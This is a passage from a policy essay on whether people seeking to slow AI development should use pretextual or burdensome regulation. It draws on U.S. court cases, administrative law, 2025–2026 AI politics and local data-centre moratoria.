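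The trouble with this argument is that anyone who believes the stakes are extreme can use it. Someone who accepts the earlier estimate that a year's delay would lose an expected 48 million lives could justify lying to defeat the campaigner's bill in the same way that the campaigner justifies supporting it dishonestly. If twenty movements are each certain that everything depends on their cause, and one of them is right, a rule that lets them all deceive the public will produce nineteen mistaken campaigns of deception and one justified one. Limiting the permission to the movement that is right would not help, because all twenty would believe they were that movement.

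A defender of deception could require more than sincere belief, perhaps evidence that impartial people find convincing. But anyone with such evidence can probably persuade people openly. The best remaining case for deception is an emergency in which the evidence is good but there is no time to explain it, and a law that works through years of paperwork is a poor response to that kind of emergency.

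The argument from extreme stakes also requires the campaigner to know that deception will work. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* accepts that the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable, exists, but argues that this doesn't mean anyone can predict how a particular statement will move it. Someone who shades the truth for strategic reasons is relying on such predictions.

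The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause supports this doubt. Anyone who had adopted a pretext in 2022 because an open call to slow AI seemed hopeless would have misjudged how soon such calls would become respectable.

### The census case

American judges have had to decide what should happen when an official's stated reason is not the real one. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would reduce responses from households with noncitizens by 5.1%, and states that feared an undercount sued.

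The Court found that, on the evidence before him, Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask the question. But about 12,000 pages of internal documents showed that he began working on it about a week after taking office, and nothing in them suggested that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director asked the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office to request the data, without success. Commerce staff eventually suggested the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, who showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department then requested the data in a letter to which Commerce staff and advisers had contributed heavily. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to get the data, the Justice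 Department declined.

In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to send back the department's decision to add a citizenship question to the census, because the only reason the department had given seemed to be invented. Officials could have tried again with a real explanation, but the census forms had to be printed, and the government dropped the question.

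The ruling is narrow. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that judges may not reject an agency's reason just because officials also had unstated ones, and that politics routinely influences such decisions. Judges should normally consider only the explanation the agency gave at the time and the evidence it collected, and may investigate further only if there are strong signs of bad faith.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point with two colleagues, wrote that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He warned that political opponents can easily accuse officials of pretext, and that the ruling would transform administrative law if judges took it seriously.

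An AI agency that required job reports partly to help workers and partly to slow research would probably survive this kind of challenge. It could lose if internal emails showed that officials wanted only delay and had looked for a more respectable reason to give. The campaigner would have broken no rule, because the duty to give genuine reasons applies to agencies, not to the people who lobby them.

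### Texas and the "undue burden" test

The best-documented dispute over whether safety rules were really meant to obstruct is about abortion clinics. In 2013 Texas passed a law that required doctors who performed abortions to have the right to admit patients to a hospital within 30 miles, and required clinics to meet the building and staffing standards of surgical centres.

Supporters said the law would protect patients. They cited Kermit Gosnell, a Philadelphia abortion doctor whom a jury had convicted of murder that year after investigators found appalling conditions in his clinic. Opponents said abortion was already very safe and that legislators wanted to close clinics. Some supporters openly wanted both to protect patients and to close clinics. The state's lieutenant governor, David Dewhurst, shared a graphic saying that an earlier version of the bill would essentially ban abortion in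 Texas. He then wrote that he opposed abortion and supported women's health, and that the bill served both aims.

At the time, states could not ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), they also could not impose an "undue burden", meaning a rule whose purpose or effect was to put a substantial obstacle in the way of a woman seeking an abortion before that point.

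In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down both requirements by five votes to three. The majority weighed their medical benefits against the obstacles they created. Texas had about 40 clinics before the law, and the number fell by about half around the time the admitting-privileges rule took effect. The surgical-centre standards would have left seven or eight. Texas conceded that there was no evidence in the case that the admitting-privileges rule would have helped even one woman get better treatment. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the clinics had not proved that the law caused the closures, some of which could have resulted from falling demand, lost state funding or a doctor's retirement.

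The majority did not need to decide what the legislators had wanted. Judges who compare benefits with burdens can strike down a useless rule or uphold a useful one, whether or not its backers are sincere. This approach avoids the search through emails that the census case required, but it makes judges decide how much a medical precaution is worth, which legislators usually regard as their job.

The Court later abandoned this test. In 2020 it struck down a similar Louisiana law, but Chief Justice John Roberts, who cast the deciding vote, rejected weighing a law's benefits against its burdens. In June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Court overruled *Casey* and held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. Judges now uphold an abortion law if legislators could rationally have thought it served a legitimate interest, such as protecting patients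 or prenatal life. Texas now openly bans nearly all abortions.

Before *Dobbs*, legislators who wanted to end abortion had a legal reason to present a restriction as a safety rule, because courts would have struck down an open ban. People who want Congress to slow AI mostly lack that excuse. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find no fundamental right to technological innovation, so judges would uphold most AI laws if they could think of a legitimate reason for them, without asking why legislators had really passed them. This would make a pretext hard to challenge in court, but legislators would usually have no legal need for one.

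### What an AI agency could lawfully do

Agencies have less freedom than legislatures, so it would be hard to slow AI by stretching the powers that agencies already have. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Two years later the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can restrict the release of AI models in general or classify AI research. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to hold a technology back.

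An agency may not act arbitrarily, even when a new law authorizes its rule. Courts can strike down a rule if officials relied on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or contradicted their own evidence. If Congress required reports in order to help workers, officials who lengthened the forms to slow research would be relying on a factor that Congress did not intend.

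An agency also has to go through a long process before it can impose new paperwork. The White House usually reviews a major rule for up to 90 days, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House reviews the rule again for up to another 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer the comments. Complex rules may need 180 days for comment alone.

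The Paperwork Reduction Act would be a further obstacle to Lowenstein's forms. Before an agency can put identical questions to ten or more people or companies, the Act requires it to explain why it needs the answers and estimate how much time and money answering will take. Mark and Scher say that approval can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 if the last review is included. These procedures would delay the agency but not the research, because companies could carry on as before in the meantime.

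Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps because they fear the agency would otherwise fall behind the technology. Exceptions already exist for military matters and emergencies. In 2003, for example, aviation officials issued a security rule on pilots' licences without asking for comments, and a court accepted that waiting would have been dangerous. An agency that openly warned of an AI catastrophe could try to use these exceptions, but an agency that claimed to be worried about job statistics would find it much harder to do so.

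Free-speech law may limit the agency further. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that made him get an arms-export licence before publishing an encryption program. The courts in his case treated source code, which people read and discuss, as a form of speech. An appeals court distinguished it from object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat the algorithms that train AI like source code, and a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) like object code. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

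If the First Amendment protects AI development, a licence requirement becomes a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before it happens. Courts allow such a requirement only if the agency has clear standards and decides promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government justifies any refusal. Judges may waive these safeguards if a scheme is neutral about the content of the models' output. Where the safeguards apply, they rule out the vague wording, long delays and arbitrary powers that Lowenstein wanted. An approval scheme such as Carlsmith's, with published standards and reasoned decisions, would have a much better chance of being upheld.

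The agency would also have to treat companies fairly. A company with a licence could probably demand a hearing before losing it, except in an emergency. It could also sue if officials singled it out for no rational reason. The Supreme Court once let a homeowner sue a village that demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. An official who kept inventing requirements for the leading AI laboratory would need evidence that the laboratory deserved them.

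Classifying AI research would be harder still to defend. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which since 1954 has made nuclear weapon design information secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. An AI version would forbid researchers to publish certain discoveries. It could slow research directly, since laboratories learn a great deal from one another's papers, but courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

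In 1979, the US government won a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons do, and in 2025 they doubted that it had comparable evidence about AI. They advise Congress to avoid blanket bans on research and to restrict only discoveries that meet the standard of immediate and irreparable harm. To meet it, officials would need a careful public record of why particular research is dangerous. They would have no such record to show a judge if they had spent the previous years justifying their rules as protection for jobs.

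## Effects on cooperation with AI laboratories and on political opposition

Even honest, lawful campaigning to slow AI could do harm by making enemies. For years this was the main practical reason people in AI safety gave for not attempting it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, expected any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would backfire, because AI researchers would come to see people working on alignment as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

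A comment under lc's post imagined a capabilities researcher who is accused of hastening the apocalypse, tells the accuser to go away, and from then on dismisses even better versions of the argument as something he has already heard. Another commenter used lc's comparison with Iran against the proposal, citing a political scientist's models in which sanctions destroyed the opposition to nuclear weapons inside Iran. A third worried more about governments, because officials in a crisis turn to experts they already trust and might not trust people who had spent years causing trouble.

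### What the friendship was worth

Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which imagined Exxon and Greenpeace at the same parties, described what safety advocates stood to lose. Advocates and AI laboratories had a long history. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was an early believer in AI safety and wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic, and most of the $580 million it had recently raised came from people convinced by its promises of caution.

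Alexander thought the AI companies' goodwill was useful, and called the argument for turning against them "pretty slim". The companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and let those teams study the newest models. Students and academics, from whom the safety field would recruit, were neutral or friendly towards it. If safety advocates attacked AI research, these people might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies were also willing to discuss stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had sometimes said he might slow down near superintelligence.

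The value of cooperating with AI laboratories depends on how likely alignment research is to succeed in time. If it has a good chance, access to the newest models could be decisive. Lowenstein thought the research would almost certainly fail on the present schedule, and someone who agrees with him would give up little by losing that access.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a LessWrong post that takes its title from Alexander's essay, argues that AI safety and capabilities researchers have more in common than his comparison to environmentalists and oil companies suggests. Safety and capabilities researchers tend to agree about what AI will become, whereas most environmentalists don't share the oil companies' belief that fossil fuels are the best way to get abundant energy. Because of this shared view, the researchers' alliance might survive a disagreement about how fast AI should be developed.

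Other people thought the safety community's friendship with AI companies had already done too much damage. In *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wrote that the safety community had created the race to AGI. Another wanted safety advocates to set aside their close ties to the industry and treat the companies as the real danger.

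### Whether asking for caution is a betrayal

People who worried about losing AI companies' goodwill often called slowing AI "defection", a game theory term for betraying a partner. Grace thought this was the wrong word because AI researchers have no right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to be careful takes nothing that belongs to them. She also thought it strange to call the existing arrangement cooperation when the companies were building dangerous machines and the people worried about this were afraid to say what they wanted.

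Grace accepted that laboratories might react badly, but she wanted people to state this as a practical worry ("we might get punished") instead of implying that they would deserve the punishment. She also feared that talk of betrayal would create bad feeling. If a man describes evenings with his friends as "cheating on my partner", his partner may well be hurt, although there is nothing wrong with seeing friends.

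She added that many researchers share the worry, citing a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%. This supports her claim that researchers have their own reasons to want caution, but it doesn't show how they would treat people who tried to slow their work. Someone can see a 5% chance of disaster and still resent a campaign against their project. A better test of Byrnes's prediction would be to ask researchers what they think of safety advocates, and whether that depends on the kind of rule those advocates want.

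Grace also pointed out that safety researchers need not do the campaigning themselves, because many other people have a stake in the matter and no friendships at DeepMind to risk. Leaving the campaigning to them protects researchers' relationships with companies only if the companies can tell the two groups apart.

Grace's argument is a good defence of openly asking for caution, but a weaker defence of regulatory burden. A researcher who fears extinction might gladly wait for a test that could catch a dangerous model, but Lowenstein's forms about jobs would do nothing to calm that fear. If the researcher learned that someone had wanted those forms because they would waste a day a week, Grace's assurance that nobody had betrayed anyone would probably not be very convincing.

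### A tactical argument for waiting

The commenter under lc's post who had for years argued against slowing AI had a different reason for staying on good terms with the industry. Governments have struggled to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous about the harm. The commenter argued that this would be much harder if climate science did not exist and the only recognised experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives. AI was in that position, in the commenter's view, because the people with the most authority on its dangers worked for the companies building it. Governments would listen if those people were persuaded, so the commenter favoured not antagonising them and holding off on calling for bans.

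The commenter changed their mind partly because the shorter forecast for AGI mentioned earlier left less time for patient persuasion. They had also assumed that a ban would become easier as AGI approached, because frightening demonstrations would alarm the public, but they no longer relied on this.

Later events supported the original assumption more than the commenter expected. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Americans grew more worried about AI during 2026, amid a series of hacks that used AI and a backlash against data centres. In NBC's exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. By then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly accepted the need to pace AI development. However, Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced models, so these changes may not have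 come soon enough.

The poll is also a problem for Byrnes's first prediction, in which he assumed that voters like technological progress too much to restrain it. He may still be right that regulation will not slow research, because the state laws passed so far are too light to do so. The poll also had no question about AGI research, and some voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills when they answered.

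### Accusations of obstruction

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and asked companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman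 rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation and that Hoffman, a well-known technology investor, took the company's side.

Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, complained instead about "weaponized regulation" that he thought was meant to slow research. This describes Lowenstein fairly, but Landau-Taylor was describing a whole movement, and most of its published proposals are either safety rules or open calls for a slowdown.

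Critics had been making similar claims since 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed standards and possible licences for the most capable models. From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* called the paper a plan for government control of AI companies and for "exactly the kind of regulatory capture" that would suit OpenAI and DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* had openly justified its proposals on public safety grounds.

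Safety advocates had given some grounds for these suspicions. In his 2022 essay, Alexander considered a rule that would let only three large companies research AGI, and only slowly. He compared it to the way big drug companies use the FDA to crush smaller rivals. As "a sort-of-libertarian", he hated the idea but was willing to accept it if necessary. The rule resembles the plan Sacks later described, although a blogger's speculation is not evidence of what Anthropic intended.

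One LessWrong essay suggests that some critics see obstruction in modest proposals because they picture a single dial that controls progress in AI, energy, housing and everything else. On this view, any restriction turns the dial down, so even a narrow exception to prevent extinction counts as opposition to progress. Someone who thinks this way will dislike a requirement to report accidents for much the same reason they dislike a ban, whatever its supporters intend.

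### A light bill in Utah

In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and former Google sales manager, proposed a bill much like the light state laws described above. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that children might use. Developers would have had 15 days to report a safety incident, compared with 72 hours in Illinois. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

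A committee of the Utah House approved Fiefia's bill without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill could not be fixed. The bill then died in the Senate. The White House opposed it even though it would hardly have slowed AI research and nothing suggests that Fiefia wanted it to.

The White House's rejection of such a light bill is the best evidence that political opposition does not depend on whether anyone is trying to obstruct AI research. People who want a much heavier bill may conclude that they have no goodwill to lose, but that is true only of the White House. The committee members who voted for Fiefia's bill were willing to support a safety rule and might not have supported a bill full of pointless forms. The proposal also did not stop Fiefia from winning a June primary against a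 sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have had other reasons to prefer him.

### Leading the Future

The AI industry soon began funding the opposition too. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, can spend unlimited sums on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that it had raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, Zac Moffatt, one of the group's strategists, said it supported candidates who understood the need for a national framework on AI.

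HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, explains that the founders copied a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. The method is to raise a very large sum and spend some of it defeating a few legislators who favour regulation, in order to deter others from supporting it.

The group mainly targeted Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. It spent about $8 million against him, more than twice the largest fine his law allows for a repeated violation. The donors were probably less worried about RAISE itself than about what other legislators might do after it. Bores lost the primary in June. Public First, a rival group that supports stricter rules, had spent $15 million to help him, so money alone does not explain the result.

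The attack also drove away some of Leading the Future's donors. Brockman had already given it $25 million and planned to give the same again, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out after "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, an investor and the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not contribute again. At the November election, 41 of the group's 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Some of the winners may not support the group's aims. Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, came out in favour of state AI regulation after the group had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him.

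Byrnes had feared that AI researchers would turn against safety advocates, but staff at a leading laboratory objected when their president paid for a campaign against one. This is limited evidence, because the reports do not include how many employees complained or what they thought of slowing AI. The campaign also targeted someone who had written a light safety law, and the staff might have been less sympathetic if he had set out to burden their research.

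The companies' 2026 requests for a slower pace are similarly hard to interpret. Alexander had hoped that friendly relations would make companies willing to slow down when it mattered, and Amodei's call that September is consistent with this. But Amodei may have made the call because he had become more alarmed by what AI could do. Nobody can say how he would have responded after years of hostile regulation, because safety advocates never tried it.

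Cooperation with the laboratories has also created opposition. Public First had raised $80 million when Scripps News reviewed its records, half of it from Anthropic. The money greatly helped candidates who wanted safety rules, but it also made Sacks's accusation easier to believe, because an AI company was now paying to elect the people who would regulate its competitors.

### Federal pre-emption

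Supporters of pre-emption want to replace state AI laws with federal law, or to stop states from regulating AI at all. On 1 July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported another attempt that November. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

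This was a reaction to state regulation in general, only part of which was due to people who fear extinction. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. States were also worried about children's safety, fraud and faked images. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the group's head, Matt Schruers, complained of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it, a problem unrelated to fears about AGI.

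A deliberately burdensome law would still strengthen the case for pre-emption. Lowenstein wanted vague rules that might contradict one another, which is what Schruers says is wrong with state regulation. Colorado's 2024 act on AI and discrimination was among the most burdensome in the country, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a lighter one based on notifying people. New York and Illinois have kept their laws, which are lighter than Colorado's original act, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason Colorado changed its law.

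Congress has been moving towards a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal from June, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July the proposal's two sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would not affect state rules for organisations that only use AI.

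States would lose the power to impose new safety duties on the companies training the most powerful models, but could still make schools and hospitals fill in forms about discrimination, which would seem perverse to someone who fears AGI. In November the bill's Democratic sponsor proposed letting states keep any law that protected people more than the federal one, which would remove most of the problem.

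Opponents of regulation will still have a great deal of power in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes there, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans, and Trump could veto the result. Supporters of a law with light requirements can look for Republicans like Fiefia, who wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks. Supporters of Lowenstein's agency would have to persuade the same people to vote for much heavier requirements, and opponents could quote his post against the proposal during the debate.

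## Whether to join campaigns that oppose AI on other grounds

People who want to slow AI research through regulatory burden may not have to design the burdens themselves. Artists want limits on training data, unions want limits on automation, privacy groups want limits on the use of personal information, and neighbours of data centres want construction to stop. People worried about extinction could help these campaigns succeed, though few of the campaigners are thinking about that risk.

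People can support these campaigns honestly. A resident can tell a town meeting that she opposes a data centre because she fears superintelligence, then vote alongside people who fear for their water supply. It is harder to tell whether the rules her neighbours support would achieve what she wants.

### Barnett's case against the alliance

Matthew Barnett argued against such alliances in December 2022, shortly after Grace's essay appeared. Artists had just staged a mass protest against AI-generated art on ArtStation, a website where they show their work, and a few were reportedly trying to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends thought the artists were wrong but wanted to side with them anyway to slow capabilities research.

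Barnett called the protesting artists "neo-luddites" and disagreed with them because he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable. He did not mind people telling the artists that they also wanted to delay AI, though for a different reason. He objected to people adopting the artists' policies because they believed any delay was better than nothing. He thought this might be mildly dishonest and expected it to backfire.

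AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and a law that restricts one of them leaves companies free to advance with the other two. Such a law would therefore change the kind of AI they build. An AGI developed when computing power is scarce would differ from one developed when data is scarce, and one of the two might be much easier to align. Barnett therefore wanted people to choose restrictions based on the kind of AI that would result. Artists choose theirs to protect their income, so their rules would help alignment only by coincidence.

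A commenter on Grace's essay guessed, without much confidence, that a ban on training runs costing over $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would stop building larger models and look for better algorithms.

Barnett's own example was a copyright law from Congress that would let companies train only on material with a very permissive licence, such as work in the public domain. American copyright can last 95 years, so the resulting model might seem like someone from before 1930. Alignment researchers can now get almost any data that is not private, but they might lose access to some of it under such a law. Barnett thought this loss could outweigh the benefit of slower progress. He did not name any data whose loss would hurt alignment research, and he conceded that nobody yet knows which data will be useful.

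He also warned that a bad set of rules may be hard to replace. If researchers later found much better rules, legislators would have to dismantle the old system before they could build a new one. He was worried about an overhang too, but less than about these other problems.

### The exception for short forecasts

Barnett allowed one exception, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. Helping vaguely friendly groups to pass poorly designed rules would then be "desperate, but sensible", he wrote. If there was more time, people would get other chances to argue for regulation on the grounds that AI could cause extinction, which he thought a better and more transparent strategy. He also expected the public to take that danger more seriously as AI improved.

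Many forecasters now expect AI that powerful within five years, though others still expect it to take decades. Barnett's exception for people who accept the short forecasts assumes that they have no better option. That has become less true now that even the heads of leading AI companies have endorsed a slower pace. Someone who thinks AGI is very close can ask openly for a slowdown and expect to be heard.

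Short forecasts also make many of these restrictions less useful. A large data centre can take two years or more to build, so a construction ban starting in 2026 would mostly remove computing power that would have arrived in 2028 or later. The ban would hardly delay AGI if it arrives in 2028. It could matter a good deal if AGI arrives in 2035, but there would also have been time to pass a better law. Shorter forecasts do, however, weaken Barnett's worry about bad rules lasting too long, because the rules have less time to do harm before AGI arrives.

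### Replies to Barnett

A reader who had organised climate protests thought Barnett was wrong to stay out of these campaigns. The organiser argued that the movements will grow whether or not anyone in AI safety joins them, especially if AI puts many people out of work. They will then get laws passed, and the organiser expected those laws to be worse if nobody worried about extinction helped to write them. The organiser also objected that Barnett had assumed the artists would reject better policies without asking them. The organiser planned to take a decent proposal to several groups, explain how it would solve their problem, and work with whichever groups agreed.

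Some evidence suggests that joining such campaigns can work. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred people in film and television urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, the state's earlier AI safety bill, although it did not address actors' pay. The governor vetoed it. Another broad coalition opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects their objections, which range from the rights of states to children's privacy. That coalition had an easy task because its members only had to agree on stopping the ban, not on what should replace it.

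Agreement on new rules is harder. A participant in the discussion of Grace's essay expected privacy campaigners who considered extinction a fantasy to keep asking for laws like the GDPR rather than limits on how many chips a company may use. They might even discourage measures against a danger they did not believe in. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking screenwriters, communities protesting against a data centre, and researchers who write about the singularity. The parts of the climate movement, by contrast, share the goal of limiting warming. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames a technical community for raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's anger into political action.

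A person can also support these campaigns because the harms they oppose are real. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study of four major American power grids between 2020 and 2025. The study found that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices most where the grid was already stretched, and that lower-income rural households bore the heaviest burden. Someone who cares about those households has a reason to make data centres pay for their own power, whatever she thinks about AGI.

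Other complaints are weaker. Andy Masley, a writer who is worried about advanced AI, has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centres and the environment. He points out that one of the most influential headlines on the subject was about a data centre using large amounts of water while local taps ran dry, but the story itself was about damage during construction, not the water used once the data centre was running.

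### Local and state pauses

Opposition to data centres became the largest of these campaigns. Training and running AI require computers, and local governments can refuse permission for the buildings that house them. In October 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people had mostly dismissed the idea out of hand. By June 2026, more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, had signed a letter asking Congress for a moratorium (Food & Water Watch, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

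*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. Ohio had more than 100 active moratoria by September. In November, all 18 Ohio communities that voted on whether to curb or ban data centres chose to do so (Henry, 2026, *Lame duck data center legislation?*). At least 18 cities and towns in Colorado have passed moratoria.

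Most of these pauses are short, and officials intend to use them to write rules. Denton, Texas, stopped approving new data centres for 90 days because of concerns about utility bills, the environment and grid reliability. Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, adopted a six-month moratorium after more than 350 residents came to a meeting about a planned 300-megawatt site, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Three hundred megawatts is about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

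In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers new data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, and lasts for a year while the state works out "consistent standards" for building them (Ars Technica, *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry*, 2026). Legislators have since passed a stricter bill, which was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Maine's legislators had earlier passed a bill to stop construction of large data centres until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, 2026).

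In August, Texas paused grid approvals for new data centres. This could affect far more computing power than New York's order, because companies that fail to get permission elsewhere often go to Texas. By the end of 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand to the Texas grid, most of it for data centres. Many of those projects will never go ahead, so the pause must affect much less capacity than that figure suggests. A company that generates its own power may also be able to build without waiting for the grid.

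More pauses may follow in 2027. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to stop new large projects on her first day in office, and legislators there are discussing an 18-month moratorium. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, also wants a moratorium. She told Boan, in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*, that more than 100 data centres are in development and that the state should first find out whether it has enough electricity to supply them.

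The stated grounds for all of these pauses are mainly electricity, water, noise and pollution. A Colorado legislator who is drafting a moratorium told KUNC that the concern "is not about the technology itself" (*Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*, 2026). She would let construction resume once the state has rules to protect water, communities and electricity bills. A company could satisfy the neighbours by paying for its own power plant and recycling its cooling water, and then train any AI model it liked.

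The alliance is therefore likely to break up when people worried about extinction need it most. Some supporters of a pause already say they want data centres on better terms. Colorado's governor-elect hopes data centres will bring jobs to towns that are losing coal plants. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), in *Jacobin* magazine, defends a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control over AI, not as an end in itself.

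Even people who agree on the grounds for opposition worry about one another's motives. Micaela Lara Cadena proposed a moratorium in July, when colleagues called it "dead on arrival". In KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), she accuses new supporters of trying to dilute it. Some of them had helped bring Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, to New Mexico.

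### The Sanders bill

The national proposal is different because its sponsors say openly that they want to slow AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill's findings include computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Sanders had discussed the danger with Hinton and Yudkowsky.

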